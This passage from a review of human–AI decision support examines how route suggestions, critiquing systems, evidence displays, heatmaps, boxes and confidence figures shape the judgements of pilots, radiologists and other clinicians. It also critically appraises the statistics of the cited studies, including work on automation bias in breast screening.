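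The table takes longer to read than the verdict, and it is only as reliable as its entries. A radiologist who already suspects cancer could also read only the cancer column, find two points in favour of cancer, and miss that the lack of fever supports a scar just as strongly.

### Suggestions that arrive with the problem

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how an early suggestion affects the alternatives that people consider. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute aircraft around storms. Like diagnosis, this planning task requires people to compare several possible answers using uncertain evidence.

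One screen showed a map with the aircraft, its possible routes and the current or forecast weather. Another listed the fuel, time and turbulence for each route. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- Sketching only: the pilot drew a route point by point, and the computer calculated the details, such as fuel use and arrival time.
- Route on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
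- Route from the start: the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case appeared.

Every pilot worked on the same four cases. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, which mattered most in the third case, when it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was safer, and the computer would find it if the pilot accepted light turbulence and rain.

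| What the pilots did | Sketching only | Route on request | Route from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

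In the project's NASA report, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues emphasise that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were four pilots and one. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the suggestion caused more bad decisions. The first case gives stronger evidence that the suggestion changed how pilots explored the options.

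The pilots' comments as they worked help explain this. In the first case, those who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the map and saw that one possible leg ran close to the forecast storm. Many then wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and chose a route further away. All but two of the other 20 pilots judged the computer's route on the national map, where it looked fine. Every version gave access to the same weather data, but only sketching led pilots to look at the important part at the right moment.

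In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who had a suggestion from the start still worked out an alternative in another direction. Several of them drew the western route and rejected it solely because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation, because a designer cannot learn from it which step of the reasoning went wrong.

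*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) describes tests of the three designs with 27 flight dispatchers and 30 pilots. Its main conclusion is that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation, not only which solution they choose. Similarly, a radiologist who sees "Probable cancer" before looking at a scan might interpret an ambiguous edge as irregular.

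Working without suggestions had its own drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch flew south of the storm, into headwinds. This used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north, and three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, one sketch-only pilot flew around the entire storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route would have.

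Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should instead offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. For the lung scan, the computer would show the strongest case for cancer next to the strongest case for a scar. They did not test this design, and they warn that people might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one.

### Comments on the user's own work

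In a critiquing system, the person works out the answer and the computer looks for mistakes. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes such a system as software that takes a problem and the user's partial or final answer, then critiques that answer. The centre considers these systems suitable for open-ended work, where nobody can program complete knowledge into a computer or where users don't want to give up the decision. Unlike advice that appears when the computer disagrees with the user's final answer, a critique can come before the user has reached one.

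Researchers have tested critiquing on antibody identification, which a laboratory must do before some transfusions. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with samples of red blood cells that carry known antigens, the molecules that antibodies attach to. If the serum doesn't react with cells that carry a certain antigen, the patient probably lacks the matching antibody, and the technologist can cross it off. The remaining antibodies must explain the reactions that occurred. The task consists almost entirely of ruling out hypotheses, and each step leaves a record that software can check.

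*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of a computer aid for this task in a pilot study of 32 certified technologists. The first version completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked it to. The second monitored the technologist doing the whole analysis and pointed out problems. Technologists made 29% more errors with the first version.

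Another experiment on antibody cases tested whether a critic is better than no aid. Technologists with a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer of four cases than a control group without one (p < .000005). They also tended to do better on a case that the system's knowledge did not fully cover.

This last result differs from the flight planner's, where a gap in the computer's knowledge produced a bad plan for the pilot to accept. If a critic lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake, it may not comment, but the technologist still has their own complete analysis. The lack of a comment could reassure people too much, as the absence of a mark on a mammogram can. A critic can also wrongly criticize a correct step.

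Critiquing would be harder to use in radiology. A technologist crosses off antibodies one by one, but a radiologist may rule out pneumonia without writing anything down until the final report. To critique such judgements before then, the interface would have to record them, for example by letting the radiologist mark a diagnosis as unlikely and select the finding that rules it out. This would take extra time on every case, even when the software finds nothing to criticise.

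### Similar cases and suspicious tissue

A pathologist who is unsure about a tissue sample may want to know what similar tissue turned out to be. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a search tool that Cai and colleagues developed for this purpose in 2019. The pathologist selects part of an image, and the tool finds similar images in a database. A neural network represents each image as a list of numbers, and the tool looks for the images whose numbers are closest to those of the selection.

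The algorithm may match images by features that matter little to the pathologist, such as the colour of the stain rather than the shape of the glands. Cai and colleagues therefore let the pathologist refine the search by selecting a smaller region, choosing good examples from the results, or specifying a feature of the tissue. A pathologist who suspects a certain cancer can then test that hypothesis by asking for images that share one particular feature and checking whether they also come from harmless tissue.

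Being able to refine the search may be important, because seeing similar cases does not necessarily change a diagnosis. The orthopaedic doctors in Milan, for example, rarely changed their answers after seeing past cases that the software had chosen. However, a pathologist who controls the search could keep refining it until the results support what they already believe. An interface could reduce this risk by always showing some of the closest matches with a different diagnosis.

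Gu and colleagues, who built a tool called Impetus, compare diagnosis to a funnel that is wide while the doctor gathers information and narrow near the conclusion. Many tools help near the narrow end, for instance by measuring something the doctor has already found. Impetus also helps near the wide end, by suggesting where to look first.

Impetus helps pathologists find breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. A scanned slide contains billions of pixels, but a cluster of tumour cells no more than 0.2 mm across can change the diagnosis from "negative" to "isolated tumour cells". Impetus directs the pathologist to regions that look very different from the rest of the slide. The pathologist labels some of them, and the model uses these labels to adapt to the new slides. Depending on its confidence, the tool then makes the diagnosis, suggests one for the pathologist to check, or leaves the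 slide for manual examination.

Eight pathologists tried Impetus, and the researchers recorded their actions and reactions. The researchers concluded that a recommendation should come with the evidence for that particular case, and that guidance must be worth the extra effort it takes. Pathologists needed help filtering out irrelevant information within a highlighted region, not just the highlight. They were willing to label tissue as they worked if it took little effort, but the researchers advise showing users how the labels improve the model. These findings are useful to designers, but they do not show whether pathologists make more accurate diagnoses with Impetus.

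### Evidence without a verdict

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller criticised the "recommend and defend" approach, in which an aid gives one answer and then explains why it is right. He argued that aids should instead help people evaluate their own hypotheses. In this approach, which he called evaluative AI, the user chooses a hypothesis and the aid shows the evidence for and against it. The user can examine and compare other hypotheses in the same way, but the aid doesn't recommend one. The table for the lung scan is a simple version of this approach.

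de Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More* (2025), tested this idea on broken forearms in children, which doctors without specialist training often have to treat. Eleven physicians and paediatricians took part as experts and ten medical students as novices. Everyone used two interfaces, in random order. One showed the X-ray and the patient's details with a recommended diagnosis and treatment, and highlighted the factors behind each recommendation. With the other, users entered a diagnosis or treatment of their own, received feedback on it, and could compare the explanations for several options.

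Medical specialists prepared all the output in advance, so no real AI was involved. In three of the 12 cases, they included an error in how far the broken bone was out of place, which led to an unsuitable treatment.

The researchers compared how much experts' and novices' results changed between the interfaces, and found no significant difference on any measure. On the cases with errors, novices seemed to lose more accuracy than experts when they used the interface without a recommendation. The difference was medium-sized (0.57 standard deviations), but it could easily have been due to chance (p = .21). With so few participants, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The direction of the difference is also unclear, because a note under the published results gives the signs of the figures the opposite meaning from the text.

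If the difference is real, a plausible explanation is that the aid still makes errors when it withholds its recommendation. If it has measured the position of the bone wrongly, its feedback on every hypothesis may be wrong too. An expert can compare the measurement with the X-ray, but a student may not know what to look for. The student could then test several hypotheses and become more confident in the wrong one. The experiment gives no good reason to expect that withholding the recommendation protects beginners from bad advice.

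The novices still tended to find the interface without a recommendation more useful for telling hypotheses apart, although this finding was also uncertain. That interface might therefore work better as a teaching tool, with a supervisor to correct mistakes, than as a safeguard for inexperienced doctors working alone.

### Cues for treating sepsis

Sivaraman and colleagues studied a wider range of evidence in decisions about how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can give fluids, drugs called vasopressors that raise blood pressure, or diuretics that remove excess fluid. Each can also do harm, and guidelines do not specify the best treatment for every patient. Doctors also have to keep revising the diagnosis, because a patient's response to treatment, such as a small amount of fluid, is evidence about what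 is wrong.

The researchers treat an interface as a collection of "reasoning cues", meaning separate pieces of information that could influence a doctor's thinking. They used eight, in four groups:

- Features of the case: what the patient had in common with similar patients, and what was unusual.
- Risk: the chance of a bad outcome, and whether it differed between treatments.
- Other doctors' choices: how often they had used a treatment, and whether most of them had agreed on one.
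- Treatments: the mention of an option, and a recommendation.

A model trained on hospital records produced the cues by finding the 100 most similar patients. The researchers combined the cues into seven interfaces. They first observed six intensive care teams at work, then asked 25 doctors training as specialists to think aloud while deciding how to treat four complex patients. Each doctor had a different AI interface for three of the patients and none for the other.

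Mentioning a treatment seemed to make doctors much more likely to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics considered them, and nine of those 12 chose them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered diuretics. One doctor said the idea probably wouldn't have come up otherwise, but seemed reasonable once it did. The comparison involves only 25 doctors (p = .07 by Fisher's exact test), but it suggests that listing an option can help when a doctor hasn't thought of it.

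Unusual features could prompt doctors to examine a case more closely. For another patient, the screen highlighted a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, but a recent heart scan had found no valve disease. The cue prompted four of the five doctors who saw it to look for more evidence to resolve the contradiction, and they decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave this patient more than a litre.

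The features that a patient shared with similar patients had no observed influence. This may be because, as in the lung example, a finding that is equally common under every hypothesis does not help to choose between them.

Recommendations mainly influenced doctors who already leaned the same way. All six doctors who saw a recommendation to withdraw one of a patient's two vasopressors accepted it, but most of the other doctors had reached a similar view. When a recommendation conflicted with a doctor's assessment, the doctor usually rejected it unless it led them to think of a new explanation for the patient's condition. Information about what other doctors had done sometimes had more effect. Some doctors reconsidered a plan after learning that hardly any others had used it for similar patients.

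The study does not show that any of these changes improved treatment. The cases had no agreed correct answers, and only five or six doctors saw each combination of patient and interface. The researchers also inferred each cue's influence from what the doctors said, and people do not always know what changed their minds.

Some of the cues could also mislead doctors while looking like solid evidence. One doctor saw that similar patients had done best when they received neither fluids nor vasopressors. A likely reason is that doctors had withheld these treatments from less ill patients. If so, the figures are weak evidence of whether the treatments work. This doctor was surprised, thought of another explanation and gave some fluids anyway. A doctor who trusted the figures might have withheld a treatment the patient needed. An evidence display therefore has to show where a comparison comes from,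 especially when it looks like the result of an experiment.

It is also unclear how researchers should judge such displays. If an aid gives no verdict, they can't count how often people agree with it. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues more broadly that studies of medical aids focus too much on trust, reliance and accuracy, and miss other ways AI can help. It calls for tests under realistic working conditions. The criticism is reasonable, but a display that takes a doctor's time should still improve something measurable, such as the number of missed diagnoses or the time it takes to find the right one.

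### Time, effort and selective use of evidence

One objection to these layouts is that diagnosticians don't have time for them. Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on a scan, and opening the evidence for each of three diagnoses adds 30 seconds. In six hours, the radiologist would complete about 31 scans instead of 36. Displaying the findings alone did not clearly improve decisions by the doctors treating injured children.

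An aid could show evidence displays only for difficult cases. If one scan in five needed the extra 90 seconds, the radiologist would still complete about 35 scans. The doctors in Sivaraman and colleagues' study supported this approach, wanting little help from an aid in the first hours of sepsis, when guidelines largely determine the treatment, and more later, when a patient was not improving.

This reply depends on doctors recognising which cases are difficult, and a doctor who is confidently wrong will not ask for more evidence. One of the intensive care doctors wanted an aid that could interrupt faulty habits of thought and make the doctor pause. A critiquing system might do this with little loss of time, because it can check every case and interrupt only when it finds a problem.

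Miller's approach also takes effort, because the user has to suggest the hypotheses. A radiologist who never thinks of a scar will never see the evidence for one. The pilots who had to sketch every route faced the same difficulty, and some missed the best route. The aid could provide a list of possible diagnoses, just as the sepsis displays included treatments. But a long list would waste time, and one of the doctors complained about having to look at options that no reasonable colleague would choose. A short list with space for the user's own hypothesis would be a sensible compromise, although it would have some influence over what the user considers, even if the aid gave no verdict.

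People may also use the evidence selectively. If each diagnosis has its own page, a radiologist can open the page for cancer, see two supporting findings and stop looking. Counting the findings on each side could also lead to the wrong diagnosis, because one strong finding can outweigh several weak ones. In the lung example, two findings favour cancer and only the earlier scan favours a scar, but that scan could outweigh both.

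Showing all the diagnoses in one table makes selective reading harder. The table follows the proximity compatibility principle, since the radiologist has to compare how well each diagnosis explains the same finding. Seeing the alternatives may not be enough. In Layton and colleagues' study, nine of the ten pilots who had an early suggestion explored other directions, but several rejected the western route for its turbulence without judging the eastern route by the same standard. A table with one row for turbulence and another for the risk of the storms closing in would have shown both problems for both routes.

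## Whether explanations and confidence figures help diagnosticians catch errors

Many diagnostic aids show supporting information beside their verdict, such as a heatmap, a list of the patient's features, an example image or a confidence figure. Designers and regulators hope that clinicians will use these additions to notice when the verdict is wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make an aid's logic clear enough for clinicians to review.

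An experiment can test this only if some of the verdicts are wrong and the researchers report those cases separately.

### What each addition can reveal

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the aid's diagnosis. If the aid diagnoses pneumonia and the colour lies over the patient's shoulder, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Colour over a shadow in the lung shows that the aid used a relevant part of the image, but not whether it classified the shadow correctly. The heatmap could look the same if the shadow were a cancer that the aid had misclassified as pneumonia.

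| Addition | Error it can expose | Error it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap or box | The verdict rests on an irrelevant part of the image | The aid misread the right part, or missed a finding elsewhere |
| Feature list | The verdict rests on a wrong or irrelevant measurement | The aid combined correct measurements badly, or lacked an important one |
| Example image | The patient's scan looks unlike a typical case | The scan looks just as much like a different disease |
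| Confidence figure | The verdict was a close call | The aid is wrong but its confidence is high |

An explanation helps diagnosticians find errors only if it tends to look different when the aid's verdict is wrong. Suppose an aid is wrong on 25 of 100 scans, and its heatmap looks odd for 60% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones. A radiologist who re-read only the scans with odd heatmaps would re-read about 23 and could catch up to 15 errors. If the aid mostly looks in the right places but misreads them, its heatmap might look odd for 20% of the wrong verdicts and 15% of the right ones. The radiologist would then re-read about 16 scans and catch at most five errors, while 16 scans picked at random would contain four on average.

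A radiologist can also use confidence figures to sort cases. If 50 of the 100 verdicts had a confidence of 94% and the other 50 had 56%, and these figures were accurate, the lower-confidence half would contain 22 of the 25 errors. The radiologist would still have to find out what was wrong with each of those 22, and would have less reason to look for the three errors in the other half.

A clinician can use an explanation as evidence when checking it against the case is faster than diagnosing the case from scratch. A radiologist can look at a boxed rib in a few seconds. Working out whether a model gave sensible weights to ten blood results could take longer than forming an independent opinion, so a busy doctor would probably accept or ignore the explanation without checking it.

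### Boxes and examples on chest X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of marking where the problem was on an X-ray. The 222 participants were radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who had less training in reading X-rays. Each participant saw written findings and a diagnosis for eight patients, and some of the X-rays were marked. The researchers attributed the advice either to an AI or to an experienced radiologist.

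The analysis covered six of the eight cases. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7% among the non-radiologists (p = .042) and by 3.4% among the radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .12). On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists substantially too. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment shows only that marks helped physicians accept or understand a correct diagnosis. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation.

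In a study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with a simulated aid that was right on six and wrong on two. They opened each X-ray before they saw the advice. One group received local explanations, which concern the particular image. For these, the aid drew a box around the region its advice was based on. The other group received global explanations, which concern how the aid works in general. This group saw a typical X-ray of the diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the aid had found the two similar.

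| Measure | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, aid right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis, aid wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on the advice, aid right | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on the advice, aid wrong | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes clearly led to more correct diagnoses when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, the two groups did about equally badly (p = .39), although the experiment had too few wrong verdicts to rule out a modest difference.

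Much of the boxes' advantage came from two X-rays. When the aid correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those with an example. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. On the other six X-rays combined, they were 97% and 93%. This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it is quick to check. A box can show a physician where to look for a cracked rib, which a picture of another patient's fracture doesn't do.

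The results for wrong advice fit the idea less well. A box around a harmless place should be as quick to check as a box around a fracture, so physicians should have rejected many of the wrong diagnoses. In one case, the aid reported a plaque on the lining of the lung when the patient had a dislocated collarbone. Only three of the 23 physicians with a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with nine of the 30 with an example. In another, the aid reported a rib fracture as a lung nodule. Physicians with a box did better in that case, with six of 27 giving the right diagnosis, compared with two of the 31 with an example.

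Part of the difficulty is that these physicians had to find the correct diagnosis as well as notice the error. Someone who rejected the plaque but missed the dislocation was still wrong, and a box in the wrong place doesn't help anyone find the dislocation. Physicians may also have treated the box as a reason to stop checking. Prinster and colleagues combined agreement and speed into a measure of "reliance without verification", which was higher with boxes whether the aid was right or wrong.

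Boxes still gave better results overall. Physicians' accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher with boxes than with examples when the aid was right, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. By the formula used earlier for recommendations, boxes are the better choice if the aid is right more than a quarter of the time. With an aid that is right on 75% of cases, physicians would diagnose about 70% correctly with examples and about 75% with boxes, which is no better than if they accepted every verdict. No group saw the verdict alone, so the experiment can't show whether either explanation was better than none.

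### A heatmap that gives the error away

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps under conditions that should have favoured them, because the heatmaps showed the aid's fault. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it.

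Each participant judged two patients without an aid and six with one. For three of the six, the ratings came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in older patients, according to the University of Michigan account.

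Participants were right 73.0% of the time without an aid. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps might therefore have prevented more than half of the harm, or none of it. They didn't make the biased model safe to use. At these rates, a hospital would lose all the benefit of the standard model if the aid was biased on about one patient in three with heatmaps, or one in five without them.

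Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating" as well as the explanation itself. On a flat X-ray, the ribs lie over the lungs, so a coloured patch over a rib may look like a patch over lung tissue. A clinician who recognises that the colour follows the bone must also know that bone density is a sign of age, and then realise that the model is using age as a shortcut. Diagnosing the patient from the symptoms and test results may be quicker than working this out. A written warning that the verdict depends mainly on the patient's age would be much easier to check, but it would require software that could identify the shortcut.

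### Confidence figures

Users can check a heatmap against the patient's scan, but they can judge a confidence figure only by learning how often the aid's verdicts with that figure turn out to be right. Participants in Prinster and colleagues' experiment could not have learned anything useful this way, because the researchers chose each figure at random between 65% and 94%, regardless of whether the verdict was right.

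The confidence figures still seem to have influenced how physicians used correct advice. Boxes had an advantage over examples only at high confidence for non-radiologists and only at low confidence for radiologists. The boxes were also more precise at high confidence, so the confidence figure alone may not explain this difference.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence figures that came from a real model. Twenty-eight clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked first without an aid, then with one that was right about 81% of the time, and its output became more detailed at each stage:

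1. a verdict only
2. the probability of each diagnosis
3. the probabilities and the location of the suspected tumour
4. the same information, with areas of high and low confidence marked separately

Each stage had ten images. When the aid's confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than in the first stage. When its confidence was higher, trust did not change significantly (p = .17), although according to the paper's abstract it rose substantially. Clinicians also reported more stress at the third stage than at the first, but their mental workload did not change significantly.

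The paper also reports that high confidence led to overreliance and made clinicians less accurate, but this probably rests on a mistake in the results. It lists a drop of 1.5 percentage points at high confidence as significant (p = .020) and a much larger drop of 8.7 points at low confidence as not significant (p = .675). If the two p-values were swapped, the estimates would have almost equal margins of error, as they do for trust. The finding would then be that clinicians did worse on images for which the aid's confidence was low, possibly just because those images were harder.

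Even without that problem, the experiment could not show whether confidence figures help clinicians catch errors, because Rezaeian and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts. All the clinicians completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have influenced the comparisons. The results do support the claim that a low figure makes clinicians more cautious, but greater caution did not improve accuracy in the earlier vehicle experiment.

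Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared confidence figures with five other additions in a different kind of health decision. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions each about planning meals for people with diabetes. For every question, they answered alone, then saw the aid's answer, and then saw it again with one of six additions. Each addition had 18 participants:

- a written explanation
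- a visual explanation
- confidence figures for the aid and the user
- a request to estimate their own confidence and the aid's
- questions from the AI about its suggestion
- a chart comparing the user's past performance with the aid's

The aid's suggestions corrected some errors and introduced others. When the aid was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had given on their own, and only 19 of their wrong answers became right. When the aid was right, 200 wrong answers became right and 62 right answers became wrong. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, although the aid was right 78% of the time.

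Chen and colleagues did not break down the results for the six additions in this way, so it is unclear whether any of them helped people return to right answers they had abandoned. Confidence figures did improve overall accuracy (p = .004). For explanations, Chen and colleagues inconsistently attribute an improvement to the written ones in the abstract and to the visual ones in the detailed results. Participants always saw the addition on their third look at a question, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think.

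Neither the requests for confidence estimates nor the AI's questions significantly improved accuracy, and participants in those groups felt less trust and comfort than participants given written explanations.

### Lists of features that doctors do not use

A feature list names the measurements behind a prediction, so it seems easier to check than a heatmap, but the measurements that most influence the prediction may mean little to a doctor. *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (2024) tested this with 47 intensive-care physicians at five Israeli hospitals. Each used a simulated aid that predicted bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) to assess three patients.

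One group of physicians saw a table of the ten features that most influenced the model. The other groups saw the measurements doctors usually use, with the normal range for each. All groups also saw charts of how the patient's condition had changed. Physicians who saw the model's features trusted the aid less (p = .05), but they agreed with its predictions about as often as the others.

All the predictions were accurate, so the loss of trust was a mistake. The physicians did not normally use the model's features to judge whether a patient was infected, so they could not easily compare them with what they expected to see in an infected patient. The list described the model correctly but did little to help them assess its prediction. The familiar table with normal ranges may also have raised trust in the other groups, so the model's features did not necessarily put physicians off.

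Another weakness of feature lists is that two methods of explaining the same prediction can produce different lists. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses about this, showing them a correct alert that a patient was deteriorating and the top three factors according to each of two methods. One list began with the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, while the other left it out.

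The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. But in a real ward they wouldn't know whether an alert was accurate, and the list of factors is supposed to help them find out. If they already believe the alert and so accept a list that omits the most important sign, the list cannot help them catch a false alert. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians first use an aid, and less as they learn how useful it is. That makes sense if clinicians judge an aid mainly by its record, but they can't tell from a good record which individual alerts are wrong.

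### What radiologists ask for

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists and 10 AI experts about aids for chest X-rays. The radiologists had all used such aids for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. They most wanted heatmaps and confidence levels, but with little text or clutter. They asked for heatmaps they could switch on and off, labels showing which abnormality each coloured region represented, and marked images the same size as the originals.

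Several diagnosticians said they formed an opinion before looking at the aid's output, then went back to the X-ray if the two disagreed. They also wanted to know which diseases the aid detected well or badly. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. A user who sees "90%" beside a coloured region could easily assume that the figure applies to the region as well as the diagnosis.

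The radiologists' requests are reasonable, but the interviews did not measure anyone's performance. One radiologist said that a heatmap increased their confidence by showing what the aid had detected. A heatmap might also increase confidence when the aid has misread the highlighted area. The radiologists also wanted a quick way to report repeated mistakes, such as flagging nipple shadows or heart monitor leads. That could improve the aid, but radiologists already recognise these errors easily, and their reports would not include errors they had accepted without noticing.

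Users' preferences can also fail to reflect differences in accuracy. Prinster and colleagues found no significant difference in how useful physicians considered advice with boxes and advice with examples, although boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the aid was right.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of an aid, but it was less clear whether they improved decisions. In several studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both.

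This seems to conflict with Prinster and colleagues' results, in which boxes did better than examples. This may be because expert radiologists created those boxes, and a few neat boxes are easier to interpret than the blurred patches that software often produces. Examples may also work best when they help a clinician tell two diseases apart, but Prinster and colleagues showed only a typical case of the disease the aid had named. When the aid was wrong, that example supported the wrong diagnosis. Researchers could test this by adding a typical case of the most likely alternative, using the same X-rays and the same wrong verdicts.

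## Breast screening, a diagnosis repeated thousands of times

Breast screening falls between repetitive and diagnostic decisions. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has to judge whether anything unusual is cancer, a harmless cyst or overlapping normal tissue, but usually does so in less than a minute. The radiologist then either recalls the woman for more tests or sends her a normal result. The common advice would call for both a sparse display and an evidence display, so breast screening is a good test of whether it is useful to divide decisions this way.

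### What a flag means when cancer is rare

Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and an aid flags 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of the healthy ones.

| Aid's output | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 5.4 | 99.4 | about 1 in 19 |
| No flag | 0.6 | 894.6 | about 1 in 1,500 |

A flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 (90% ÷ 10%), and the absence of one divides them by 9, so the two are equally strong evidence. But cancer is still unlikely after a flag, because the odds are so low to begin with.

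A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year with this aid would see about 500 false flags and 27 correct ones. The other 3 cancers would be among nearly 4,500 unflagged mammograms. The radiologist would learn from experience that most flags are false and that unflagged mammograms are almost always free of cancer. A radiologist who then dismissed every flag would be right about 95% of the time, but would miss 27 of the 30 cancers. Barely looking at the unflagged mammograms would lead the radiologist to miss at most three cancers a year, which might not come to light until the women developed symptoms.

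Real aids can come close to these figures. The software in the Swedish MASAI trial gives its top score, 10, to about a tenth of mammograms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites retrospective studies in which that tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found by screening. It contained only 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

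Interval cancers make a low score less reassuring. Women in the trial who had standard screening had 5.0 screen-detected cancers and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. If the top score caught 87% of the screen-detected cancers and 45% of the interval cancers, about 1 in 560 women without that score would have cancer, not 1 in 1,500. Many of those cancers would have been impossible to see at screening, since Lång and colleagues report highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram in only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers. Better software doesn't necessarily catch more of the rest. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but still only about 45% of interval cancers.

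### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorizing breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

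The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct category. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
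| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so experience mainly helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions. If these rates applied to all 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% and the very experienced ones on about 71%. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70%.

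The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so these falls in accuracy show the difference between right and wrong advice, not how much harm the aid did compared with having no aid. Unaided accuracy was probably between the figures in the two columns. A wrong BI-RADS category is also less serious than a missed cancer, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision about recall.

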